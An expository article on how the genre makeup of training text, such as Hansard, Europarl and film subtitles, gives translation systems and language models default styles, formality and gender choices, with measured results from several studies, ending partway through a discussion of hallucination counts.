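# How the genre makeup of training text shapes what language models do outside that genre

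## Genre, domain and how a model comes to have a default style

Computer programs that write, translate or transcribe language learn from large collections of text, known as corpora. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in many documents. A translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations. Much of the available text comes from a few kinds of source, such as parliamentary records, statutes, scripture, news, subtitles, old books and web pages. People use the trained program on other kinds of text, such as text messages, doctors' letters or homework questions, and it can carry some habits of its source text into these uses. Researchers have looked for such habits in machine translation, speech recognition and general language models.

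### Genre, register and domain

*Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, defines a register as a variety of language that belongs to a particular situation and its purposes. Two people in conversation are present to each other and answer each other, so conversation is full of *I*, *you* and questions. A news writer addresses nobody in particular and seldom mentions her own feelings, so news has few of these. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. Biber and Conrad keep the word "genre" for the conventions that shape a whole text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. People who build language technology rarely observe that distinction. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) notes that they mostly write "genre" for what corpus linguists call register. The distinction doesn't affect the cases below, so here either word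 means a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as a debate, a sermon, a manual or a news report.

"Domain" is a looser word than "genre". In machine translation it usually means text from one source, which may differ from other sources "in topic, genre, style, level of formality, etc." (Koehn and Knowles, 2017, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*). A system is out of domain when someone uses it on text unlike its training text.

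A drug leaflet might read "Do not take this medicine if you are allergic to ibuprofen", and a film subtitle might read "You took the whole pack?" Both lines concern pills, but leaflets and subtitles usually differ in both topic and genre. Leaflets are about illness and name compounds and side effects, while films can be about anything. Leaflets also give instructions in complete sentences, whereas film characters blurt things out and use slang and first names. In German, the leaflet addresses its reader with the polite *Sie*, and two friends in a film say *du*. In the corpora that Koehn and Knowles used, medical sentences averaged 12.9 words and subtitles 8.2. If a system trained on leaflets garbles film subtitles, its training data may have lacked the words, which is a matter of topic, or it may have learned to write like a leaflet, which is a matter of genre. The poor result alone shows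 a domain effect, and showing a genre effect requires holding the topic constant.

*Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) accepts the bundling and prefers to define a domain by its source, because subject labels are unstable: "medical" data may mean clinical reports or public health advice. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, objects to defining domains by source because the source of a new sentence is often unknown, while its topic and genre usually show in the text. One company's recruitment notice, product specification and advertisement share a topic and much of their vocabulary but belong to different genres.

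Text from a single source can also vary. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on two samples of Twitter posts. It labelled 97.9% of words correctly in held-out *Journal* text, 92.3% in one Twitter sample and 67.2% in the other, where about half the words had not appeared in its training text.

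### Translation systems and their scores

Developers train a translation system on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Statistical machine translation (SMT) cuts these pairs into short phrases, stores each phrase with its likely translations, and assembles a new sentence from these translations. Neural machine translation (NMT) instead uses a neural network to encode the source sentence and generate the translation word by word, based on the source and the words already generated. For language pairs with plenty of data, such as English and German, NMT has been the leading approach since 2016.

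Human judges rate a translation for adequacy, meaning whether it keeps the sense of the source, and for fluency, meaning whether it reads as normal language. A translation can do well on one and badly on the other. Koehn and Knowles give the example of a German clause saying that police closed in on (*einkesselte*) a man. Their SMT system left the German verb untranslated, while their NMT system produced "police stabbed him". A reader with no German can see that the SMT output is broken but can't tell from the NMT output that it is wrong. When fluent output has no basis in the input at all, researchers call it hallucination.

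Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most experiments report BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference translation. BLEU gives no credit for a good paraphrase. It also barely distinguishes between kinds of mistake, so a polite pronoun where the reference has a familiar one can lower the score as much as a wrong noun.

Van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues tried to separate genre from topic in *What's in a Domain?* (2015). They collected Arabic news articles and reader comments on them, so that each pair of texts shared a subject, and obtained English translations of both. They then trained a statistical machine translation system on data balanced as far as possible between the two genres and across five topics. The system scored 19.9 BLEU on news and 16.0 on comments, a gap of 3.9 points. Scores differed between topics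 by 0.6 points on average and 1.1 at most.

On average, genre mattered more than topic, but the gap between genres ranged from 1.6 points for culture and health to 7.7 for politics, which was the easiest topic in news (21.3) and the hardest in comments (13.6). Political comments contained a good deal of Egyptian dialect, and across all the comments, 43% of the unknown words that a bilingual annotator classified were spelling errors. The system had seen as much comment text as news, so it did worse on comments because they are harder to cover, not because it carried over patterns from news. A gap in scores between genres can also come from the difficulty of the text, which is different from a default style.

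### Why some kinds of text dominate

Developers mostly take the text they can get, and institutions produce text in an unusually convenient form. Parliaments pay reporters to transcribe every word and editors to tidy the transcript, then publish it for free. Bilingual parliaments such as Canada's, whose record is known as Hansard, do this in both languages. The European Union has to issue its laws in all its official languages. Courts publish judgments in a fixed format. Churches have had scripture translated into well over a thousand languages, with numbered verses that make the versions very easy to match. Broadcasters produce timestamped subtitles. Archives and libraries hold many books whose copyright has lapsed.

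Conversation has none of these advantages. Someone must get consent, record it and pay a typist for several hours of work on each hour of talk, and hardly anyone has a reason to translate the transcript. Yet Biber and Conrad point out that conversation is the kind of spoken language most people produce most often.

Koehn and Knowles's German–English corpora illustrate the result, with 18.1 million words of European law, 14.3 million of medical text, 9.8 million of the Koran and 114.4 million of subtitles. The Koran has some 6,200 verses, but its corpus holds 480,421 sentence pairs, about 77 per verse, because it matches many translations of the book with each other. Subtitles provide dialogue in bulk but are an imperfect substitute for the missing conversation, because screenwriters invented the lines and subtitlers shortened them to fit the screen.

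Researchers choose text out of habit as well as convenience. Plank traces the treatment of newswire as "normal" language to the Penn Treebank, an annotated collection of *Wall Street Journal* text from the late 1980s, and considers this status largely an accident of history and availability. Of the 39 languages she charted in a later multilingual collection of parsed text, 32 had news and six had any spoken language. The open web covers a broader range of text, but very unevenly. In the English web collection that Myntti and colleagues sorted by register, interviews and speeches made up about 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while encyclopaedia-like description made up about 695 billion.

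### From a lopsided corpus to a default

A general language model takes shape in two stages. In pretraining, developers run next-word prediction over a very large body of text. In post-training, they use further examples and graded answers to turn the result into an assistant. The pretraining text is a mixture, and one can write it as such:

p(text) = Σ over genres g of w(g) × p(text | g)

Here w(g), the weight of genre g, is its share of the training text, and p(text | g) is the probability of a given stretch of text within that genre. The idea goes back to work on how models pick up a task from a few examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats each training document as beginning with the draw of a hidden "concept" that governs its wording, so a good predictor has to infer the concept from the words so far. *In-context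 learning and Occam's razor* (2024) includes style among the things such a hidden variable may represent. Genre can be treated as a hidden variable in the same way.

Given an input, Bayes' rule says how probable each genre has become:

p(g | input) = w(g) × p(input | g) ÷ Σ over all genres h of w(h) × p(input | h)

The prediction is then an average of what would come next in each genre, with each genre counted in proportion to its revised probability. The original weights serve as a prior, the expectation before the input has narrowed the choice.

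Suppose, using invented numbers, that an English–German translation system trains on 90% parliamentary debate and 10% film subtitles, and that *you* becomes the polite *Sie* 95% of the time in debates and 20% of the time in subtitles. The input "Do you agree?" appears in one of every 10,000 sentences in both genres, so it gives no evidence about genre. The probability that it comes from a debate stays at 90%, and the chance of *Sie* is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%. The input "You okay, man?" appears in one of every million debate sentences and one of every thousand subtitle sentences. Weighting these rates by each genre's share of the training text gives 0.9 × 0.000001 for debate and 0.1 × 0.001 for subtitles, so the probability of debate falls below 1%.

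| Input (all figures invented) | Probability of debate, given the input | Chance of *Sie* with 90% debate in training | Chance of *Sie* with 50% debate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you agree?" | 90% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| "You okay, man?" | 0.9% | 20.7% | 20.1% |

Rebalancing the corpus changes the probability of *Sie* by thirty points in the unclear case and by less than one point in the clear one. Translation systems usually output the likeliest wording, which strengthens the default further, because the user gets *Sie* every time whether its probability is 87.5% or 57.5%. In this example, debate would have to drop below 40% of the corpus before "Do you agree?" was translated with *du*. If the corpus contained no subtitles, their weight would be zero, and no input, however colloquial, could raise it.

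Unclear inputs are common. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) stresses that domain is not a property of single sentences and that many sentences are entirely neutral, yet translation systems typically work one sentence at a time. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) use the opening "Albert Einstein was", which could continue with his nationality, his profession or a compliment. They define a prompt's ambiguity as one minus the probability of the most likely task given that prompt. By that measure, "Do you agree?" scores only 0.1 in the invented example, even though all the confidence comes from the weights rather than the sentence. Their proof that adding examples sharpens the inference also requires a limit on how uneven the prior may be, because an extreme prior can outweigh the evidence in the prompt.

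This account is an explanatory sketch, not a measured law. Xie and colleagues proved their result for a simplified kind of artificial text and assumed a model that had learned its training distribution exactly. Tests on real models suggest that the account isn't literally true. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift, on average, as it takes in data it has generated itself. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested for this property and found violations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked models to state their probabilities as evidence came in. The models generally broke Bayes' rule, but did far better once they could reason at length and run code. This result bears less directly on genre, because stating a belief differs from choosing a pronoun. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025)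 reasonably defends such sketches on the grounds that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that only roughly approximates it, and that the departures are informative.

There is a measured relative of the mechanism, for word frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that language models encode the overall frequency of each word in a single direction of their output layer. They computed how heavily each prediction leans on it, as an exponent λ:

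p(word | context) ∝ (corpus frequency of the word)^λ × (support from the context)

At λ = 1 the frequencies count in full, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, and at λ = 0 they do not count at all. The exponent was high at the start of a passage and fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and it jumped back up where they had spliced two Wikipedia articles together. Larger models relied on frequency less, and so did 12 of 13 models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics. Models therefore do fall back on frequency, but how strongly they do so varies by model, which the simple mixture formula does not account for. Liu and colleagues did not measure an equivalent exponent for genre.

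Post-training adds its own default, the voice of a helpful assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave a model a plain instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by text in another character's voice. The model assigned very low probability to the opening words, but the mismatch faded over the next several dozen tokens. The paper rightly calls a Bayesian interpretation of this speculative, since simply imitating the preceding words would produce much the same pattern.

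### What can carry over

Wording and style are what a model picks up most directly from its sources. These include sentence length, favourite phrases and the use of the formal German *Sie* where a friend would say *du*. Such habits may do no harm, or they may make a letter slightly insulting. The mixture formula fits this case best because it describes which words come next.

Errors of meaning arise when a default outweighs the content of the input. Liu and colleagues give a small example in which a model had to solve a problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends" it produced a comma, one of the most common tokens in any corpus, and then divided the cookies among the four friends, leaving out the host. The word "invited", which would have led it to count the host, already had a probability of 16%. When the researchers reduced the influence of word frequency,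 "invited" became the most likely next word and the model answered correctly. Over 1,536 such problems, the best setting of this adjustment removed 14.3% of that model's errors. In a repeat on nine models, all improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant.

The genre makeup of training text may also affect an assistant's conduct or attitudes, meaning whether it refuses, flatters or deceives, and what opinions its answers favour. To explain this, the sketch needs two further assumptions. The first is that an assistant's decisions work like continuations of texts that describe similar situations. The second is that the pattern survives post-training, whose purpose is to change conduct. A translation system that sounds like a parliament is not evidence for either assumption.

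## Translation systems trained on parliamentary debates

### Hansard and Europarl

Canadian law requires Hansard, the record of the country's parliamentary debates, to exist in both English and French, and government translators translate each speech into the other language overnight. In the 1980s, a research group at IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text in computer-readable form, with the corresponding French. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes a system that used this text to learn to translate from counts of words and word pairs, without a dictionary or a grammar. The researchers extracted about three million sentence pairs by matching sentences of similar length, and around 99% of the pairs were translations of each other.

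Accounts of how the text reached IBM are anecdotal. In The Walrus, Christine Mitchell repeats a story that the IBM researcher John Cocke heard about the text from a stranger on an aeroplane, and that a tape later arrived with no covering letter. She found no official record of a request for the text or of its release.

Brown, Lai and Mercer (1991) found in *Aligning Sentences in Parallel Corpora* that English sentences in the Hansards of 1973 to 1986 averaged 24.2 tokens. This is roughly three times the length of the subtitles that Koehn and Knowles used. Sentence lengths followed a smooth curve except at two and four tokens, where there were many stock phrases. The Hansards also contain longer formulas, such as "Mr. Speaker, I rise on a question of privilege".

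Brown and colleagues found that IBM's first translation model gave *bravo* as the most likely French equivalent of "hear", ahead of any form of *entendre*, the ordinary verb. The pairing came from parliamentary debates, where English-speaking members show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The model also gave "hear" about an even chance of producing no French word at all, which accounts for two *hears* becoming one *bravo*. These probabilities were measured, but nobody reported how the system translated a sentence like "I can't hear you", where the neighbouring words might have led it to the correct verb.

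In *Europarl*, Koehn (2005) describes downloading the European Parliament's proceedings from 1996 onward from its website and matching the different language versions sentence by sentence. The second release held about 30 million words in each of 11 languages. The Parliament allowed anyone to reproduce the text with an acknowledgement, so he avoided the usual negotiation over copyright. Because the same debates existed in every language, he could train 110 translation systems, one from each language into each of the others, in about three weeks. The page for a later release, *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011*, lists 21 languages. Only one version of each speech is the original, and the others are translations, which have traits of their own.

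Koehn tested his systems on debates from the last quarter of 2000, which he had kept out of training. Scores ranged from 10.3 BLEU for Dutch into Finnish to 40.2 for Spanish into French. This is a fair way to compare languages, but the test sentences came from the same parliament as the training text, so the scores don't measure how well the systems would translate a letter or a film.

### A Hansard system outside Parliament

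In *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, Irvine, Morgan and colleagues (2013) studied the errors that a translation system trained on parliamentary debates makes on other kinds of text. They trained a French–English statistical system on 8.1 million sentence pairs of Hansard from 2001 to 2009, then used it to translate news commentary, drug guidelines from the European Medicines Agency, scientific abstracts and film subtitles.

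Statistical systems use a language model of the target language to favour fluent output. Irvine and colleagues added one trained on English from the new domain, and adjusted the system's settings using a few thousand sentence pairs from that domain. These changes removed some of any parliamentary style the English might otherwise have had, and let them concentrate on the stored phrase translations.

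A heading from the medical text shows the main kinds of error. The system translated the French "mode et voie(s) d'administration" ("method and route(s) of administration") as "fashion and voie(s) of directors". Hansard did not contain *voie(s)* in that form, so the system copied it into the English. Irvine and colleagues call a failure on an unknown word a "seen" error. *Mode* occurred in Hansard but was never translated as "method", so they would class "fashion" as a "sense" error. "Directors" is what they call a "score" error. Hansard contained *administration* translated as "administration", but the system gave "directors" a higher probability, presumably because the French for "board of directors" is *conseil d'administration*.

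The fourth error type in their S4 scheme is "search." A translation program can't examine every possible sentence, so it discards candidates that look weak as it goes and may discard the best one. Keeping 200 candidates instead of 10 gained about one BLEU point in every domain, and keeping up to 1,000 gained nothing more. Irvine and colleagues therefore kept 200 throughout and did not study search errors further.

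To count the other three types they devised Word Alignment Driven Evaluation, or WADE. It links each French word to its counterpart in the human reference translation and to whatever the system produced for that word. A link counts as correct if the reference word is among the system's words. Otherwise the category depends on the system's phrase table, its store of phrases and their translations:

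- If the French word is missing from the table, the link counts as a seen error.
- If the table has the French word but not the reference translation, it counts as a sense error.
- If the table has both, it counts as a score error.

WADE requires an exact match, so a good synonym counts as a mistake. Even on Hansard text, the system got only 67.6% of links right. On the four other kinds of text, it got between 55.8% and 57.4% right.

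To estimate how much each type of error damages the translation as a whole, which error counts don't show, Irvine and colleagues built a second system from Hansard plus parallel text from the new domain, and moved parts of its phrase table into the Hansard system. They called this procedure Table Enhancement for Translation Analysis, or TETRA. To estimate the effect of unknown words, they added only phrases containing French words absent from Hansard. For missing senses, they added only new translations of French phrases already in the table. For errors in scores, they cut both tables down to the phrases they shared and replaced the Hansard system's probabilities with those of the mixed system.

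| Text translated | Hansard system, BLEU | Gain from unknown words | Gain from new senses | Gain from new scores | Hansard plus new-domain data, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | about 23.8 | 0% | 1% | 0.1 (1%) | 24.2 |
| Medical | 28.7 | 2.3 (8%) | 1.9 (7%) | 1.3 (5%) | 36.6 |
| Science | 26.1 | 1.6 (6%) | 1.2 (4%) | 2.6 (10%) | 32.2 |
| Subtitles | 15.1 | 0.9 (6%) | 1.3 (9%) | 1.3 (8%) | 18.5 |

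(The paper prints 22.81 for the Hansard system on news, but its own percentages fit only a figure near 23.8.)

These differences came from small additions to the phrase table. For medical and scientific text, the new words or senses enlarged it by less than 0.6%. A large amount of Hansard text did not make up for their absence. A system trained only on 139,000 sentence pairs from scientific abstracts scored 30.7 BLEU on science, 4.6 points more than the Hansard system, which was trained on 58 times as many pairs.

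Adding new vocabulary fixed only some of the errors, because words already in the Hansard data could have different meanings in the new domain. In scientific abstracts, *mesures* often means "measurements", but the Hansard system's likeliest translations were "savings", "actions", "issues" and "provisions". Similarly, *article* means "paper" in a journal, but in Hansard it means a "clause", a "section" or part of a "standing order". Even when the right translation is added to the system's table, the system may not choose it. New medical data changed the status of 4.9% of all links that had been sense errors. Slightly fewer than half of these became correct, and the rest became score errors, meaning that the right translation was now available but another scored higher.

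Adding news data to the Hansard system, by contrast, raised the share of correct links only from 57.4% to 57.8%, and missing senses and bad scores did little harm in news. A likely reason is that commentators and members of parliament discuss many of the same things in similar words. The size of the news corpus can't explain the small gain, because the science corpus was about as large and improved the score by six points. Some of the apparent vocabulary gap came from spelling. When Irvine and colleagues standardized American, British and Canadian spellings, the effect of unknown words in news fell by more than half. Most earlier work on adapting translation systems had used news as its new domain, so it had tested the move out of Parliament on the easiest of these four cases.

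These are domain effects, and much of the loss on drug guidelines probably comes from the change in topic. Subtitles are a better test of genre. Unknown words were no more common in subtitles than in news, and verbs made up 35% of the sense errors, compared with 23% in news. The vulgar French verb form *emmerde*, which the subtitlers translated with an obscenity, appeared once in the Hansard training text, where it was translated as "annoying". This is clearly a difference in how people talk, but Irvine and colleagues did not measure how much of the overall loss came from such cases.

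### Polite and familiar address

Forms of address offer a cleaner test, because the topic can stay the same while the pronoun changes. In the previous section's invented example, a system trained mostly on debates translated "Do you agree?" with the polite German *Sie*. The best measurement of such a default comes from the opposite kind of corpus, film subtitles. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) trained an English–German neural system on 5.58 million sentence pairs of subtitles. They used grammatical rules to label 0.48 million of the German sentences polite and 1.09 million familiar. The rest contained no form of address.

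The system then translated 2,000 new subtitle sentences containing *you* or a related word. The human translations included 524 polite sentences and 1,047 familiar ones. With no instruction about politeness, the system produced 351 polite sentences and 1,471 familiar ones. Among sentences that were either polite or familiar, the polite share was 31% in the training text, 33% in the human translations and 19% in the system's output. The system used the familiar form even more often than its training text did, as one would expect of a program that outputs the most likely wording each time.

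Sennrich and colleagues could override the system's default level of politeness. In training, they attached a politeness marker to a random half of the English sentences, and at test time they added the marker they wanted. "Give me the telephone!" became *Gib mir das Telefon!* by default and *Geben Sie mir das Telefon!* with the polite marker. The system produced a polite or neutral sentence 96% of the time with the polite marker, and a familiar or neutral one 98% of the time with the familiar marker. "You foolish boy" stayed familiar regardless of the marker, which seems right.

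Matching the marker to the human translation of each sentence raised the score from 20.7 to 23.9 BLEU. That gain is an upper limit, since the marker was taken from the same translation used to score the output. In a random sample of subtitles, where most sentences don't address anyone, the gain was 1.4 points.

By the same reasoning, a Europarl system should lean towards *Sie*, since members of parliament rarely call each other *du* in a debate. But this is an inference, because Sennrich and colleagues trained their system on subtitles, not Europarl. A parliamentary corpus with almost no familiar forms could also leave a system unable to produce them well on request, a problem their subtitles did not pose.

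### The gender of the speaker

The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. In French, a man says *je suis heureux* and a woman says *je suis heureuse*, so a translation system has to choose between them. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2018), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, added information about speakers to Europarl to study this choice. Men spoke 67.39% of the sentences in the English–French part, and women spoke 32–33% in each of the ten language pairs they used in experiments. If a system has no other clue to the speaker's gender, this two-to-one majority makes the masculine its best guess every time.

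For each of the ten pairs, they trained an ordinary neural system and one that saw the word FEMALE or MALE at the start of every English sentence. The tag raised the French score from 37.82 to 39.26 BLEU but had little effect on the other languages. Italian gained 0.29 points and Portuguese 0.22, while Spanish, which also marks a speaker's gender, lost 0.19. Danish gained 0.31 and Finnish lost 0.47, although neither language has this kind of agreement. Shifts of a few tenths may therefore be chance differences between training runs, and only the French change is clearly larger than that.

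Vanmassenhove and colleagues also split the French test by speaker and singled out sentences containing *I*:

| English–French test sentences | BLEU without tag | BLEU with tag |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken by men | 37.58 | 38.71 |
| Spoken by women | 37.75 | 38.97 |
| Spoken by men, with *I* | 39.00 | 39.66 |
| Spoken by women, with *I* | 37.32 | 38.57 |

Without the tag, women's sentences scored as well as men's overall, but among sentences containing *I*, women's scored 1.7 points lower. The tag narrowed that gap to 1.1. A masculine default would produce this pattern, though men's and women's sentences also differ in content. The default can't fully explain the results, because the tag helped men's sentences overall almost as much as women's, and correcting a masculine default should help men's sentences little.

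Vanmassenhove and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to word choice. The tagged system matched the human translator's *plusieurs remarques*, while the untagged one wrote *un nombre de commentaires*, which is also correct. In the corpus, *crois* ("believe") ranked 303rd among men's words and 373rd among women's, while the less assertive *pense* ("think") ranked about the same for both.

They give examples of wrong genders but did not count how often each error occurred. The untagged system wrote *heureux* for a woman, and the tag corrected it. In another sentence, both systems used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman, and in a third, the untagged system called a male vice-president a *vice-présidente*. All the test sentences also came from Europarl, so the experiment only examined a default within parliamentary debate. It did not test how that default affects the translation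 of a private letter.

### Language models as translators

Many people now translate with general language models. Parliamentary records are a small part of these models' training data, so a default in their translations can't be attributed to Europarl, though the same two choices still reveal it.

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) measured the formality of translations by Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, when no register was specified. They counted only outputs with a recognisable formal or familiar marker.

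| Target language | Formal in casual chat | Formal in call-centre dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| German | 10.6% | 78.0% |
| French | 65.8% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 56.3% |
| Italian | 1.4% | 29.4% |
| Japanese | 36.8% | 69.9% |

The model adjusts its politeness to the kind of conversation, as a system that infers genre from its input should, and its default level varies by language. In French, it can be stiff in a way that users might notice. It translated "I am glad that you agree", a sarcastic message between two women who are friends, with the formal *vous*, and wrote *content(e)* to cover either gender of speaker. When the prompt described the situation, it switched to *tu* and a lighter phrase. This is only one example, but the chat figure for French suggests that it is not an isolated case.

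Merx and colleagues suggest that language models fall back on the written register of their pretraining text. They found that translations of social media posts were rated less suitable for their audience in languages with a more formal default in casual chat (a correlation of −0.96), while the default in call-centre dialogue had no such relation to ratings of news translations. However, the comparison covers only seven languages, which differ in much besides their training text, including how elaborate their polite forms are. The researchers did not vary the pretraining text, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

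An explicit instruction largely solves the problem of formality. When asked directly for a formal or informal register, the model complied in 95.0% of the cases that the test could score, compared with 50% expected by chance. When given a description of the situation that never mentioned formality, it did almost as well, at 93.1%. Merx and colleagues reached that figure after replacing one scenario, an online forum for strangers, which they had intended to be formal. The model treated the forum as formal in Hindi and Japanese but not in German or Spanish, which probably reflects real custom better than the test did.

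Instructions also helped most with the genres furthest from edited prose. A second language model scored each translation out of 100 for how well it suited its purpose. Instructions raised the average score by 16.5 points for conversation and by 2.5 for how-to texts, where the uninstructed translation was presumably already close to what the reader wanted. Newer models still benefited, with GPT-5.4's average score across five languages rising from 85.3 to 95.7.

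Problems with gender have been harder to fix. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested models on sentences about people in various occupations, such as a housekeeper who "helped clean the room". The models translated three versions of each sentence, using *he*, *she* and *they*, into Italian, Spanish, French and German. With *they*, which doesn't indicate gender, 69% to 93% of the gendered translations were masculine, depending on the model and language. This partly reflects ordinary usage, since all four languages traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown sex.

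A more informative test changes *he* to *she* and checks whether the model changes the occupation's gender to match. General models got both versions right in only 10–24% of pairs. TowerPlus, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with extra training for translation, scored 64–87%, but it also had the strongest masculine default of all the models, at 89–93%. In the mixture formula, this means its training made it far more responsive to evidence but left the prior in place.

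Manna and colleagues then switched off up to 20 attention heads in the translation-tuned models, choosing those that responded most to the pronoun. Attention heads are components that carry information from one word to another. Correct feminine forms became much less likely, while the likelihood of masculine ones hardly changed, so the models may rely on these heads only when departing from the masculine. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, found that language models were not generally better at choosing the correct gender than older dedicated translation systems. All of these models are small by current standards, and those in the later study have seven to nine billion parameters.

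These sentences are about third persons, whereas Vanmassenhove and colleagues studied speakers. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) also studies speakers, in systems that translate recorded English speech into three Romance languages. The part of the system that writes the translation had a strong masculine default that did not depend on the audio, but the sound of the voice could override it. The systems did this by linking the gendered word back to "I", which has no grammatical gender but carries the sound of the speaker's voice.

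With written text, someone has to supply the missing information. In one of Merx and colleagues' tests, the clue to a person's gender appeared only in the preceding sentence. Gemma-3-27B used the right gender in 47.0% of cases when given the sentence alone, 67.5% when given the paragraph, and 72.9% when an instruction stated the gender. The true rates are higher, because the scoring can penalise an unrelated article, such as the *le* in a date. Even so, the model made more errors when an instruction stated the gender than when one stated the level of formality.

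Further training on translation can also remove a model's ability to follow such instructions. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) tested whether models still followed requests about formality, grammatical gender and length after this training. Techniques that protect a model's general abilities during the training did not preserve its ability to follow translation instructions. A developer who specialises a model in this way may therefore improve its translations but lose the ability to correct their defaults through instructions.

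## Five translation systems, each trained on one kind of text

The 2013 Hansard system's failures were often easy to see, because this statistical system copied unknown French words straight into its English output. Neural systems rarely show such obvious signs of failure. In 2017, Koehn and Knowles trained statistical and neural German–English systems on one kind of text at a time, then tested each system on every other kind. Each system learned only from its own corpus, so the results describe an older technology than the general language models many people now use for translation.

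### Each system on each kind of text

Four of the corpora were the European laws, medical texts, Koran translations and film subtitles whose sizes appear above. The fifth, labelled IT, held about three million words from software projects such as Ubuntu and OpenOffice. Koehn and Knowles trained one neural and one statistical system on each corpus, and another pair on all five combined, then tested every system on sentences they had kept out of training. Each cell below gives the neural system's BLEU score first and the statistical system's second.

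| Tested on | Law system | Medical system | IT system | Koran system | Subtitle system | System trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| Medical | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 | 45.1 / 42.2 |
| IT | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 | 35.3 / 44.7 |
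| Koran | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 17.9 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 | 26.4 / 20.8 |

On the kind of text they were trained on, the two types of system scored about the same, with neural systems ahead on software and subtitles and statistical ones ahead on the rest. On other kinds of text, the neural system scored lower in 17 of 20 combinations of training and test text, averaging 3.9 against the statistical system's 6.8. On law, for example, the neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9 and the statistical one 10.2. Neither system produces usable translations at these scores, so the statistical systems' lead makes little difference to a user.

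The subtitle systems did best out of domain, but their training corpus had six times as many words as the next largest, which complicates comparisons between columns. The five sources also differ from each other more than usual. Koehn and Knowles note that Europarl, TED talks and news commentary are much more alike, so a more ordinary mismatch should harm translation less.

Koehn and Knowles also printed each system's translation of one subtitle, *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"). These translations show what the failures looked like, which BLEU scores don't.

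| Trained on | Neural output | Statistical output |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| IT | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

Three of the four out-of-domain neural outputs belong to the genre of the training text. One is the title of a document from the European Medicines Agency (then abbreviated EMEA), one reads like a software message, and one is a religious admonition. The law system's output is not English. The Koran system's output, "Take heed of your own souls", may retain something of the input, since it is still a command addressed to the listener. As with the earlier "police stabbed him", a reader could not tell from the sentence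 alone that it is an error. The statistical systems also picked up phrases from their training text, such as "In order to implement", but three of the four left German words in place.

The sentence is a good test of genre's effect because it has no specialist topic. But it is only one example, and Koehn and Knowles did not count how often such outputs occurred.

### Counting hallucinations

That count came from Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. They used the same five sources but a newer type of network, the Transformer, which also underlies today's language models. They trained a Transformer and a statistical system on the same 1.1 million medical sentence pairs and tested both on all five kinds of text. On the four non-medical kinds, the Transformer had caught up with statistical translation, averaging 11.7 BLEU against 11.8.

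The two systems still failed in different ways. Müller and colleagues took a random sample of 100 sentences from each kind of text. An annotator saw each German sentence with an English translation, without knowing which system had produced it, and judged whether the translation was adequate, partially adequate or inadequate. The annotator also judged fluency from the English alone. Human translations, mixed in with the rest, served as a control. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partially fluent.

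| Translation | Hallucinations, medical text | Hallucinations, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical | 1% | 4% |
| Human | 2% | 2% |

One system translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment" and added a cross-reference to section 5.2.

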